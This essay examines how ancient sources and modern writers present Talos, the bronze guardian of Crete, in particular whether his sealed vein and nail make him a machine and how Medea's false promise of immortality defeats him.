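Mayor distinguishes two kinds of artificial being in myth. Some are lifeless matter that a god brings to life, such as Adam or Pygmalion's statue Galatea. A smith or inventor builds the others, using the tools and materials of a human workman but with far better results. She puts Talos in the second group and describes him as "made, not born". She admits that myths rarely explain how such beings work, but Talos has a conduit, a fluid and a seal, which she takes as a sign that people had thought about how he worked.

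She also defines a robot as something that moves by itself, has a source of power, senses its surroundings and processes what it senses to decide what to do. Talos meets this definition because he runs on ichor, spots ships and throws stones at them. But a human watchman would also meet it, if food counts as a source of power. The case that Talos is a machine therefore depends on his having a maker and a sealed vein.

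The historian Minsoo Kang disagrees with her. In an article for Rorotoko about his book *Sublime Dreams of Living Machines*, he begins the history of automata with inventors such as Hero of Alexandria, who designed moving figures of people, animals and gods. But he classes Talos with mythical creatures that merely look like robots. He separates these from objects that magic brings to life, devices that people really designed, and the imaginary automata of moral philosophy. Smithsonian magazine's *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of Crete* quotes his conclusion that Talos was "not a mechanical being but very much a living creature".

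Mayor replies that ancient sources describe Talos as "made, not born", and asks what living creature has a metal body and "a nonblood circulatory system sealed with a bolt". She accuses Kang of a superficial reading of one passage in Apollonius, where Talos is the last of a race born from ash trees. Mayor considers the passage a purely literary allusion to Hesiod. Apollonius is certainly alluding to Hesiod, but this is all he says about how Talos came into being, and it is almost the opposite of "made, not born".

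Apollonius also answers most of her question. The other men of the bronze race presumably had metal bodies too, and the gods have a fluid that isn't blood, but all of them are alive. That leaves only the bolt, which isn't in Apollonius's version.

Even if Hephaestus made Talos, Talos need not be a machine. Colavito points out that in creation stories all life is made. A 2019 review of Mayor's book in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* raises a similar difficulty, using the book's own evidence that some ancient gems show Prometheus hammering together a human skeleton. If people could think of their own bodies as something a god had assembled, they may not have seen Talos as artificial and themselves as natural.

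Mayor's earliest evidence for a maker is Simonides, who, she says, called Talos a *phylax empsychos*, an "animated guardian", made by Hephaestus. But *empsychos* literally means "with a soul inside", and Greeks commonly used it to distinguish living things from lifeless ones. The phrase may come from the compilers who paraphrased Simonides's lost verses. If it is his own, the earliest writer to give Talos a maker also described him as alive, as Kang does.

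The words for the vein don't settle the matter either. Apollonius uses the more mechanical term, *syrinx* ("pipe"), even though his Talos comes from a race born from trees. Apollodorus uses *phleps*, the usual word for a vein, although he mentions Hephaestus. In Smithsonian magazine, the Harvard classicist Gregory Nagy mistakenly says that Apollonius used the term for a vein instead of the simple word for a pipe.

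In a 2023 blog post, Colavito objects that no Greek source mentions programming in the modern sense. Mayor puts "programmed" in quotation marks, and she may mean only that Talos does the same thing every day. The texts don't support anything stronger, because they show him only doing a job, as any guard does. Colavito adds that ghosts might drive a sentient being mad but not a programmed robot. This second objection is less convincing, because we don't know how a Greek would have expected a bronze machine with eyes to react when a sorceress attacked its eyes.

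Mayor and Colavito disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Colavito accepts that by the fifth century BC people imagined Talos as an android with a bolt holding in his ichor. He mainly objects to the idea that the story began that way, because he thinks Talos was first a god and then a living statue. When he first criticised Mayor's book, in 2018, he said he had not read all of it. Mayor replied in the comments that he had jumped to conclusions and that she did discuss the different versions.

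Mayor also notes that inventors in Alexandria were building self-moving devices when Apollonius was writing there. One machine of that century was a wine servant by Philon of Byzantium. *Automata for the people* (Sajip, 2026) describes a reconstruction, nearly six feet tall, in a museum at Heraklion in Crete. When a drinker puts a cup in the servant's palm, a lever in her arm opens valves and wine flows through her jug. But such machines may count against reading Talos as mechanical in the *Argonautica*, because Apollonius could have known about them in Alexandria and had very probably heard of the nail, yet he left the nail out and gave Talos a family.

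The reviewer in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* thinks that the earliest automata, in Homer, were probably magical, and so came to Mayor's book as a sceptic. The reviewer nevertheless considers Talos Mayor's strongest evidence, because his death reveals how he is put together. The Greeks couldn't have built him, but they could have imagined how somebody might. However, they sometimes thought of Hephaestus as a magician, and people who don't understand a thing may conclude that it is supernatural. The reviewer concludes that the book "reinvigorates, rather than settles" the debate about magic and craft. This seems fair, so anyone who wants to call the weak point a piece of engineering has to argue for it separately for each version of the myth.

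### Four things the weak point could be

Besides a kill switch or an exploitable flaw, the weak point might be a secret entry that the maker built in for himself and hid from the owner. Or it might be a by-product of manufacture, a hole the maker had to leave because of how he built Talos. Such a hole could also be a flaw, since an enemy who learned of it could exploit it.

To tell a kill switch from a flaw, we need to know who put the weak point there, who knew of it, who had a right to use it, and whether it was used as its maker intended.

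| Version | Who put it there? | Who knew of it? | Who had a right to use it? | What happens to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollonius | Nobody, as far as he says | No character, as far as we can tell | Nobody | Talos grazes it on a rock |
| *Library*, drugs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Perhaps nothing |
| *Library*, false promise | Not stated; Hephaestus, if he made Talos | Medea | Not stated | Medea pulls out the nail |
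| *Library*, arrow | Not stated; Hephaestus, if he made Talos | Perhaps Poeas | Not stated | Poeas shoots Talos there |
| Sophocles | Unknown, though it was fated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Vases | Not shown | Medea and at least one Argonaut | Not shown | A youth uses an implement on what is probably the nail |

All four explanations assume a maker, so strictly speaking none of them applies to Apollonius's Talos.

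The kill switch reading fits the myth least well, because a kill switch needs an authorised person to use it. Zeus, Europa, Minos and Hephaestus all have some claim to authority over Talos, but none of them stops him in any surviving version. The woman running away on the Ruvo krater may be Europa, which would place his owner at the scene, but only as someone fleeing it. Medea and the Argonauts, who kill him, are the intruders he is there to keep out.

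The ankle is also an impractical place for a kill switch, because anyone who needed to stop Talos quickly would have to catch him and get hold of his foot. Minos could perhaps have ordered him to stand still first, but he would hardly need a switch if Talos still obeyed him.

The best argument that the vein was a kill switch is that the nail comes out. A divine smith could presumably have closed the vein permanently, so he may have wanted someone to be able to open it. But he would also have needed a removable nail if he expected to refill Talos.

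A secret entry suits Hephaestus's character better. He built the chair that trapped his mother Hera, and he made Pandora, the artificial woman whom Zeus sent to punish mankind. Greeks were used to the idea that his gifts might contain something the owner would regret. A secret entry might also explain how Medea knew about the nail. Mayor recounts that Medea's father owned two of Hephaestus's fire-breathing bronze bulls, and that Medea helped Jason survive them. So she had grown up with Hephaestus's work, and her aunt Pasiphae was married to Minos.

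But no ancient writer uses any of this to explain what Medea knew. None says that Hephaestus had a grudge against Minos, hid the nail from him or told Medea about it, and none describes Hephaestus using the nail as a secret way to disable Talos.

The simplest explanation is that Talos's nail is a stopper, like a jar's. Sajip writes that the bolt "was devised to keep his lifeblood, ichor, from leaking". The opening would then be a by-product of how Talos was made, as in Cook's casting theory.

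Another exhibit in the museum at Heraklion, a vending machine for holy water from the first century AD, has a stopper that its maker intended people to use. As Sajip explains, a coin drops onto a small scale connected to the stopper, which rises and lets the water out. The inventor put the stopper there, worshippers knew how to work it, and anyone who paid was entitled to do so. Talos's nail differs on the last point, since nobody in any version of the myth is entitled to remove it.

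"Exploitable flaw" fits the version with the false promise fairly well, since Medea is an opponent who knows about the nail and uses it against its evident purpose. Poeas may do something similar, if he aimed his arrow at the ankle deliberately. But "flaw" may still be unfair to Hephaestus, because a jar isn't defective just because a thief can pull out the stopper. If Hephaestus made a mistake, it was leaving the nail where an enemy could reach it.

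### Twelve possible stories

The usual modern version comes from Apollodorus's *Library*, which gives two origins for Talos (the bronze race or a gift from Hephaestus), two forms (man or bull) and three deaths. These details can be combined in twelve ways, though Apollodorus doesn't say that people told all twelve versions.

Most modern retellings combine the versions in which Talos is a bronze man, Hephaestus gives him as a gift, and Medea tricks him with a false promise. They also add that Hephaestus built him. Only two of the twelve possible combinations of variants include both Hephaestus and a nail that Medea pulls out, and in one of those two Talos is a bull.

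The number of combinations also depends on how we read the Greek. Frazer's translation treats Talos's origin and form separately. In Aldrich's, which appears in Theoi's *Talos*, each origin has its own form. Some say Talos was of the bronze generation and a bronze man, while others say that he was given to Minos by Hephaestus "and was a bull". With three deaths, that makes six combinations, and none of them is the usual modern story, because the Talos whom Hephaestus gave away is always a bull. Frazer is closer to the Greek, which mentions the bronze man after both origins. If the older editors were right that "bull" is a proper name, Talos has only one form, and there are again six combinations, which now include the modern story.

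Most retellings leave out the bull. Circo del Herrero's *Quotes from Gods and Robots by Adrienne Mayor*, a blog connected with a series of novels about automata, includes him and suggests that robots can sometimes transform.

Popular reference works present Talos's manufacture by Hephaestus as the normal version of the myth. Mythopedia calls it "the standard account", and HowStuffWorks' *Meet Talos, Killer Robot From Ancient Greek Mythology* attributes it to "the more popular versions". It is the normal version in modern books, but too little survives to show that it was in antiquity. Theoi lists Talos as "forged by Hephaistos" and cites the *Library*, though the translation further down the same page says only that Hephaestus gave him to Minos. *Digital People* (2004) had already called Talos the god's "great robotic achievement" before Mayor's book appeared.

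### How Apollonius acquired a bolt

Most retellings combine the versions, usually by joining Medea's gaze, from Apollonius, to the nail in the *Library*. In The Economist's *Mechanical beasts and where to find them*, a review of Mayor's book, Medea mesmerises the robot and then removes a rivet from his ankle. On Greek Gods and Goddesses, a popular mythology site, she makes him scrape the nail itself, which turns Apollonius's graze into a mechanical failure. A blog post, *Talos first robot* (2011), has Talos pull out his own nail under her spell. No surviving ancient text includes this detail, though it would explain how she defeated him without going near his foot.

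Mayor herself combines ancient versions of the story. In Technica Curiosa's *Talos* (2019), an article she adapted from her first chapter, Medea persuades Talos to let her remove the bolt, and the ichor flows "out like molten lead". The persuasion comes from the *Library* and the lead from Apollonius. She also describes Hesiod as one of the first poets to write about Talos. Hesiod describes the bronze race, but according to her book, the oldest written description of Talos is by Simonides.

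In Mayor's retelling, the vein runs from Talos's head instead of his neck. This change already appears in the nineteenth-century *Dictionary of Greek and Roman Biography and Mythology*, which Theoi reprints. The dictionary's entry also says that the nail closed the vein "at the top", which would put the weak point at his head instead of his ankle.

Some modern writers wrongly attribute the nail to Apollonius. His *Argonautica* has no nail, and Medea doesn't touch Talos. A 2019 Stanford report on Mayor's research says that the poem describes Medea defeating Talos by removing a bolt at his ankle. The report attributes this statement to Mayor, but the reporter may have shortened what she said. The science site Phys.org reprinted the report as *Ancient myths reveal early fantasies* (2019). In the same year, the classics journal *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* also stated that Medea destroys Talos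 in Apollonius "when she pulls out a pin".

The mistake is easy to make after reading Mayor's chapter. Mayor tells Apollonius's story, with the gaze, the rock and the cut ankle, but just before that she says, as part of the same scene, that a bronze nail or bolt sealed the vein and that Medea recognised the ankle as Talos's weak point. Her critic Colavito contrasts Apollonius's magic with Apollodorus's nail, but he makes a similar slip when he writes that Talos grazes his ankle in Apollonius, "thus dislodging the nail".

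Smithsonian magazine goes further. It quotes Apollonius's lines about the thin skin, adds a nail or bolt, and says that the poem describes Talos's "internal computational system in depth". Apollonius gives the vein about three lines, and they don't describe any computation. Other journalists have been more careful. Science News reports the glare, the stumble and the cut correctly and attributes the nail to other versions, and Ancient World Magazine keeps the *Library*'s different accounts of Talos's death separate.

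Apollonius gives the longest ancient account of Talos's death and the only one with a full scene. If it mentioned a bolt, it would be strong evidence that Talos was designed. Since it doesn't, the poem is the best evidence for a Talos whom nobody made and who dies without anyone aiming at his weak point. The review argues that when Medea removes the pin, she makes readers think of mechanics, so Talos seems like advanced human engineering. That argument survives the correction, but it would apply to the Montesarchio krater instead.

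### The plug in the film

Many people know Talos from the 1963 film *Jason and the Argonauts*, with stop-motion animation by Ray Harryhausen. In the film, Talos is a colossal bronze statue that comes to life when Hercules steals from the treasure beneath it. The goddess Hera tells Jason to look to the giant's heel. Jason unscrews a large round plug there, and the giant's fluid pours out. Talos clutches at his throat, cracks and falls. Medea plays no part because the film moves the episode to the outward voyage, before Jason has met her.

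The plug in Talos's heel in the 1963 film *Jason and the Argonauts* looks more like a kill switch than anything in the ancient sources does. It is clearly part of the statue's construction, it opens by hand, and Hera knows what it does. But Hera is Jason's protector and doesn't own Talos, so Jason opens the plug as an opponent, without the owner's permission.

Colavito thinks that much of the modern discussion of Talos is influenced by the film, and Mayor's book gives him some support. In her acknowledgements, Mayor names the film's Talos as one of the images that led her to collect stories about animated statues, and her first illustration is a bronze cast of Harryhausen's model. She also writes that audiences pity the giant because Medea tricked him, but, as Colavito noticed, Medea isn't in that scene. The slip is small, but it shows how easy it is to confuse the film with the *Library*.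 One of Colavito's readers suggested that Talos seems robotic in the film partly because of stop-motion, in which an animator moves a model slightly between frames.

The film probably encouraged people to put the plug in the heel, as HowStuffWorks does, though the story of Achilles could have had the same effect. The film may also be the source of the screw that comes off Talos in Sutherland's account in *Advanced Ancient Technology*, since no ancient text mentions a screw. But the comparison with machinery predates the film. Sutherland and Mayor both quote a brief history of robots that William Tenn wrote for *Popular Electronics* in 1958, five years before the film. Tenn suggested that the vein could have been Talos's main power cable and the pin his fuse.

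### Who calls it a vulnerability?

Tenn's fuse is the closest any of these writers comes to a switch. Engineers make a fuse weak on purpose, so that it fails before something more valuable does. It isn't a kill switch, because nobody operates it and it protects the machine. But pulling it out does cut the power, which is roughly what Medea does in the *Library*.

"Kill switch" and "off switch" don't seem to be established terms for Talos's nail, even among writers who call him a robot, and very few scholars, if any, use them. Mayor, who has written more about him as a machine than anyone else, writes about weaknesses instead. In Smithsonian magazine she calls the ankle his "industrial weak spot" and says that Medea "exploits these flaws", just as there will always be a hacker who does so. Technica Curiosa also compares Medea to a hacker.

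She comes closest to the idea of a kill switch in *The Ancient Forerunner of AI*, the Engelsberg Ideas essay to which Colavito was responding in 2023. There she asks how humans could "control, disable, or destroy a powerful, unstoppable machine", and what happens if someone needs to interrupt its automatic response. But that question arises when a machine has no reliable kill switch. In her telling Talos has none, and Medea stops him by "hacking the system". Moreover, from Minos's point of view Talos had not malfunctioned, since he was doing his job until an intruder disabled him.

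"Vulnerability" is much more common. It can mean a place where something can wound you or, in computing, a defect in a system that an attacker can use. TheCultural.me's *The Duality of Talos in Apollonius of Rhodes's Argonautica* uses the older, bodily sense when it calls the thin membrane Talos's "only vulnerability", and it also stresses that he comes from a race of men. *From Myth to Machine*, on the Greek news site iefimerida, gives Talos "a single, fatal vulnerability" sealed by a bolt and says in the same passage that he "was programmed". Next to "programmed", "vulnerability" suggests a design defect, though the older sense also fits, since Achilles too had a single, fatal vulnerability.

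Greek Gods and Goddesses is more explicit, comparing the nail to a cork and calling it "a flaw in his creation". By contrast, Sajip, writing in September 2026, describes Talos as "programmed, we might say" but treats the bolt as a seal that works until Jason removes it.

In a column for the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, Juan Diego Soler compares Talos with the language models behind programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. He tells the story of the false promise, correctly presenting it as one version of the myth, and says that today's AI services have also had an intrinsic weakness from the start. Their developers trained the models on enormous amounts of material from the internet, so the models make mistakes and can give out dangerous information. The developers then add barriers to restrict the models' output.

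Of the four explanations, the by-product is the closest match, because the models' weakness comes from what they are made of. The parallel is loose, however, because that weakness can harm the models' users. Talos's vein never made him attack the wrong ship, and until someone opened it, it endangered only him.

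## Modern readings of the promise as manipulation through desire

Even someone who knows about the nail has to get close enough to pull it out, and Talos throws rocks at anyone who approaches. In one of the three accounts of his death in the *Library*, Medea reaches his ankle after promising to make him immortal. Some modern writers, above all Adrienne Mayor, think his desire for immortality was a second weakness that Medea had found.

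### The argument and its steps

In this reading, Talos understands speech, knows he can die and doesn't want to. He believes Medea's promise and lets her reach his ankle, so she defeats him by exploiting that desire. Apollodorus tells the whole episode in part of one sentence, so readers have to infer or supply most of this themselves.

| Step in the argument | Support in the *Library* |
|---|---|
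| Talos understands what Medea says | Implied, since she makes him a promise |
| He knows that he can die | Implied, though he may only have been unsure |
| He would like to live for ever | Implied, since the offer would otherwise be useless |
| He is afraid of death | None: modern readers supply this |
| He believes Medea | Implied, since she deceives him |
| He agrees to the removal of the nail | None: modern readers supply this |
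| Medea draws out the nail, the ichor runs out and Talos dies | Stated |

Talos might have wanted to live for ever so that he could go on guarding Crete, rather than because he feared death. No ancient writer suggests this motive, but it fits the sentence in the *Library* as well as fear does, and it would make him a devoted servant.

Talos also may not have agreed to have the nail removed. In modern retellings, Medea usually makes removing it a condition of her offer, but Apollodorus says only that she made the promise and then pulled out the nail. He doesn't say that she mentioned it to Talos, so she could have used the promise to get close and then pulled the nail out before he realised what she was doing.

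Even if Talos feared death and accepted Medea's promise, desire only partly explains why she succeeded. He also had to trust her, or he would have kept throwing stones however much he wanted to live. Apollodorus emphasises her deception, whereas modern readers emphasise his desire. The *Library* supports a modest version of the modern argument, in which Medea reached the nail by lying to Talos about something he would have liked to have.

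### Mayor's account of what Talos knew

In *Gods and Robots*, Mayor writes that the myths never fully resolve whether Talos has agency or feelings, but she tells a version in which the outcome depends on his feelings. Medea subdues him with drugs and makes him hallucinate "a nightmare vision of his own violent death". Medea then plays on his "emotions" (the quotation marks are Mayor's) and convinces him that she can make him immortal, but only by removing the rivet in his ankle. "Talos agrees", and the ichor flows out.

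The nightmare of his own death gives Talos an obvious reason to accept Medea's offer, but no surviving ancient text includes the nightmare. The closest parallel is in Apollonius, where Medea sends phantoms against Talos, but Apollonius doesn't say what they looked like. The drugs come from a different version in the *Library*. Mayor seems to have arranged three separate deaths as three stages of one. She may be right that the drugs and the promise once belonged together, but Talos's fear of death comes from her arrangement.

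The nightmare also weakens the argument from desire. If Medea frightened Talos by magic and then offered him a way out, she was exploiting a fear she had just caused. That is still manipulation, but it is weak evidence of what he wanted before the *Argo* arrived.

Mayor introduces this account as belonging to "older versions" of the story than the one in Apollonius. The nail does appear in older versions, but the promise first appears in the *Library*. Her paragraph about it has no note in *Dioses y robots*, the Spanish edition, so readers can't check which ancient source she had in mind. Her shorter pieces make the promise seem older still. In an animated lesson, whose script is on the subtitling site Amara, Mayor tells the story of the promise and then dates the first record of "this story" to about 700 BC. In her essay for Engelsberg Ideas, she dates the myth to the time of Homer, who,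 as Colavito objects, doesn't seem to mention Talos.

Mayor says more about Talos's mind in these shorter pieces. In Technica Curiosa, Medea guesses that such a lifelike automaton might have human-like desires. In the Engelsberg essay, Talos is "unaware of his own nature", open to persuasion and afraid of death. The animated lesson gives him an inner life his victims could hardly have imagined. He accepts Medea's bargain because he doesn't know he is mechanical and is "human enough to long for eternal life".

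For the trick to work, Talos only has to be unaware that losing the nail will kill him, or to trust Medea to prevent it. People who know they have veins have still let quacks open them. Whether Talos mistook himself for a man of flesh is a separate question, which no ancient source addresses. It would be a strange mistake, since in the stories about Sardinia he jumps into a fire and heats himself until he can burn people to death.

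Mayor compares Talos's slow death with that of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), who begins to tell the story of his "birth" as his memory fails. His manufacturers had invented that story, just as the makers of the replicants, the artificial people in the *Blade Runner* films, gave them false memories. Both comparisons concern our pity for a dying machine more than the way Medea defeats Talos. HAL says he is afraid, but the astronaut who shuts him down doesn't tempt him with anything. A closer parallel, which Mayor doesn't use here, is in the first *Blade Runner* (1982), where the leader of the very short-lived replicants goes to his maker to demand a longer life.

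In Technica Curiosa, Mayor adds *Frankenstein*, *Her* and *Ex Machina* to the list of stories whose themes the myth anticipates. *Ex Machina* (2014) does involve manipulation through desire, but with the roles reversed, since the machine escapes by exploiting a young man's attraction to her.

Mayor also mentions research showing that people attribute feelings to robots that behave like humans and have a name and a personal story. She uses it to explain why audiences feel sorry for Talos. It could equally explain why modern writers, including Mayor, keep adding to his hopes and fears.

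### Colavito's complaint

Colavito says Mayor prefers the death in Apollodorus to the better-known one in Apollonius. He suggests this is because Apollonius's version sounds magical, while the nail is easier to fit into a story about technology.

The complaint is fair about Mayor's article in Technica Curiosa, which introduces the *Argonautica* as the source of Talos's most memorable appearance but then tells the story of the promise instead of the gaze. It applies less to her book, which describes the gaze first and at greater length.

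Colavito's explanation works better for the nail than for the promise, because a removable nail suits a machine but a wish to live for ever doesn't, at least as machines are usually understood. Elsewhere in the same post he argues that the Greek sources treat Talos as a sentient being, and the promise is some of the best evidence for that view. Mayor would answer that Talos is a hybrid. In Technica Curiosa she writes that his being swayed by suggestion revealed his mixed nature, part human and part machine, but it shows only that he had a mind.

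### Is it important that Talos is artificial?

If Talos is a machine, his desire is surprising, and much of the modern interest in the promise comes from that surprise. But the trick would work just as well on a creature that was born. Medea offers Pelias's daughters a similar false cure for their father, and they believe her. Mayor's book has a chapter on the human longing for immortality, including that of Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who searches for a way to escape death. Any of these people might have listened to Medea, and a man with a nail in his ankle would have died the same way Talos did.

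Smithsonian magazine, summarising Mayor's argument, says that Medea uses hypnosis and persuasion on Talos, and that both should work only on humans. Hypnosis is a poor test of humanity, because Medea had already put the serpent at Colchis to sleep. Persuasion requires language, but the Greeks could imagine manufactured beings that had it. In the *Iliad*, Hephaestus has golden maids who can think and speak. He made both them and Talos, so Talos could plausibly hold a conversation too.

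No ancient source says that Hephaestus gave Talos a desire for immortality or that Hephaestus was surprised by it, although Mayor believes he was. In a 2019 interview quoted by Smithsonian magazine, she said that neither Talos's maker nor the person who deployed him expected him "to develop his own desires and make decisions on his own". The magazine attributes the change to his long exposure to human beings and contrasts him with Pandora, who stuck to her purpose.

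This is hard to reconcile with Apollonius and the *Library*, where Talos runs round the coast and throws stones at visitors. He does spend time among people in the *Minos*, where he takes the laws round the villages, but Colavito reads that Talos as an ordinary man with a nickname. Apollodorus shows no surprise that a bronze man could want something. The desire is unexpected only if we assume that Hephaestus meant to build a guard without desires.

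*Acts of Creation*, the Washington Examiner's review of Mayor's book, argues instead that a thing is artificial if its maker had to know it completely before making it, down to the position of every part. Our creations therefore seldom surprise us in the way our children constantly do. If Mayor is right that Talos developed wishes his maker hadn't foreseen, then by this standard Talos behaved more like a son than a product.

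The same reviewer separates being made from being mechanical, since Adam was made but was flesh and bone. Machine learning seems to the reviewer closer to begetting than to making, because developers run millions of small experiments until something works and don't understand how the result works. If that is right, an artificial being could surprise its makers. But a word that covers Adam, Talos and a computer program doesn't explain why Medea's lie succeeded.

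The reading also works if Talos belongs to the bronze race, and may even be more convincing. Colavito quotes Hesiod's account of the bronze men, who were terrible but destroyed one another, and whom "black Death seized". As the last of them, Talos would have known that bronze men die and had good reason to hope for an exception. Hesiod doesn't mention Talos, and no ancient writer gives him this motive, but it explains his wish without requiring a maker, a design error or a period of learning from humans.

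Mayor's Engelsberg essay describes an artificial guardian whom Medea could not have tempted. In 1596 the English poet Edmund Spenser put an iron man called Talus into *The Faerie Queene*, as squire to a knight who travels about dispensing justice. Talus feels no pity, has no interest in anyone's motives, and severely punishes an extortioner who tries to bribe him. Mayor is concerned with what such a judge would do to the people he sentences, but Talus also shows that being artificial doesn't make a guard easier to manipulate. A promise of immortality would not have swayed him, and the Argonauts would have needed their archer to defeat him.

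### What each death requires

Talos only needs to have a body for the arrow to kill him. Comparing what each of the four deaths requires of him shows how unusual the promise is.

| Death | What Talos must have | Distance | Must the killer know of the weak point? | Must Talos cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze (Apollonius) | Sight, and perhaps a mind that phantoms can disturb | Medea stays on the ship, out of range of his rocks | No | No, though he grazes his own ankle |
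| Drugs (*Library*) | A mind that drugs can derange | Not stated | Not stated | Perhaps, if she tricked him into taking them |
| Promise (*Library*) | Understanding of speech, a wish to live for ever, and trust | Medea is within reach of his ankle | Yes | Probably, by letting her approach |
| Arrow (*Library*) | A body with a vulnerable ankle | Bowshot | Only if Poeas aimed there | No |

The version with the promise is the only one that depends on what Talos wants. It is also the only one in which the killer certainly has to know about the weak point and stand beside him. In Apollonius, Medea could use her attack on an enemy who wanted nothing and had never heard her voice. So desire is Talos's weakness only in the version with the promise, which may be a late one.

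All three of Medea's methods affect the eyes or the mind, while Poeas's arrow would kill Talos even if he were blind and senseless. This difference probably has more to do with Medea than with Talos. She is a sorceress who subdues the serpent with song and potion and deceives Pelias's daughters. A storyteller who wanted her to kill a bronze man would naturally choose a similar method, whether or not he had thought about Talos's inner life.

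The promise is also the most dangerous plan of the four. If Talos had doubted Medea, she would have been standing close enough for him to crush her. If the drugs and the promise were once a single story, the drugs would have protected her, but then we couldn't tell whether Talos held still because he wanted immortality or because she had driven him mad and he no longer knew what was happening.

### The motive in recent retellings

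Many modern writers leave out the promise. In The Economist, Medea overcomes Talos by mind control. In Prospect, she puts him into a magic sleep, which doesn't depend on his wanting anything, and cuts the membrane in his foot. The sleep is new and may come from the story of the serpent, which she also puts to sleep.

Writers who include the promise tend to explain why it worked, and their explanations differ. In a Washington Examiner review, Medea makes the automaton self-aware and "thereby terrified of its own mortality", then suggests a procedure to cure this. The reviewer presents the scene half-jokingly as science fiction, but it nearly reverses Mayor's explanation, in which Talos falls for the trick because he doesn't understand what he is. Apollodorus's sentence in the *Library* is open enough to fit both.

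In Mental Floss's version, Talos lived among humans, began to behave like them and felt emotions, and by the time the Argonauts arrived he had "come to fear death". Medea told him that she could make him immortal if he removed the nail. Apollodorus's *Library* has neither the gradual change nor the fear, and in it Medea pulls out the nail herself. When Talos removes it himself, Medea can kill him through his desire for immortality, without touching him. The article finds it ironic that he caused the death he feared, an irony that depends on the added fear.

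Mental Floss also calls Apollonius's membrane "artificial skin", although the Talos of that poem came from a race born of ash trees. The article then links his feelings to his ichor and concludes that our own artificial intelligence will remain simple machinery until we can recreate the blood of the gods. No ancient writer says that ichor gave Talos emotions. If it did, his capacity for desire would come from the divine part of him, and the promise would show nothing about how a machine might come to want something.

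Jason helps with the nail in two of Mayor's versions, as she thinks he does on the Montesarchio krater. In the Engelsberg essay he and Medea unseal it together, and in the animated lesson he removes it while she mutters incantations. Talos is more trusting in these versions than in the *Library*, because he has to hold still for two strangers whose ship he has been trying to sink.

Juan Diego Soler's column in El Espectador follows the *Library* more closely and gives Talos no history of fear. But Soler adds an enchantment that makes Talos stop throwing rocks, and the promise then lets Medea get close to his ankle. The enchantment explains how she got past the rocks, which Apollodorus leaves unexplained.

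Soler is mainly interested in the people who might be listening to such promises now. He writes that technology magnates share a vision of humanity as an intergalactic species, in which humans of flesh and blood are only an awkward intermediate stage. He worries that money for ever more powerful systems will come at the expense of health and education. He says he hasn't been able to decide whether we are Talos, taken in by promises of immortality, or the Cretans, asleep under the protection of a fallible tool, though we may be both.

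Soler's comparison with Talos needs only a false promise and someone who believes it, and the *Library* provides both. Soler applies it to human beings, so it doesn't matter whether Talos was a machine. He adds the sleeping Cretans himself. Neither Apollonius nor Apollodorus says what the islanders were doing when Medea killed their guard, or how they managed without him.
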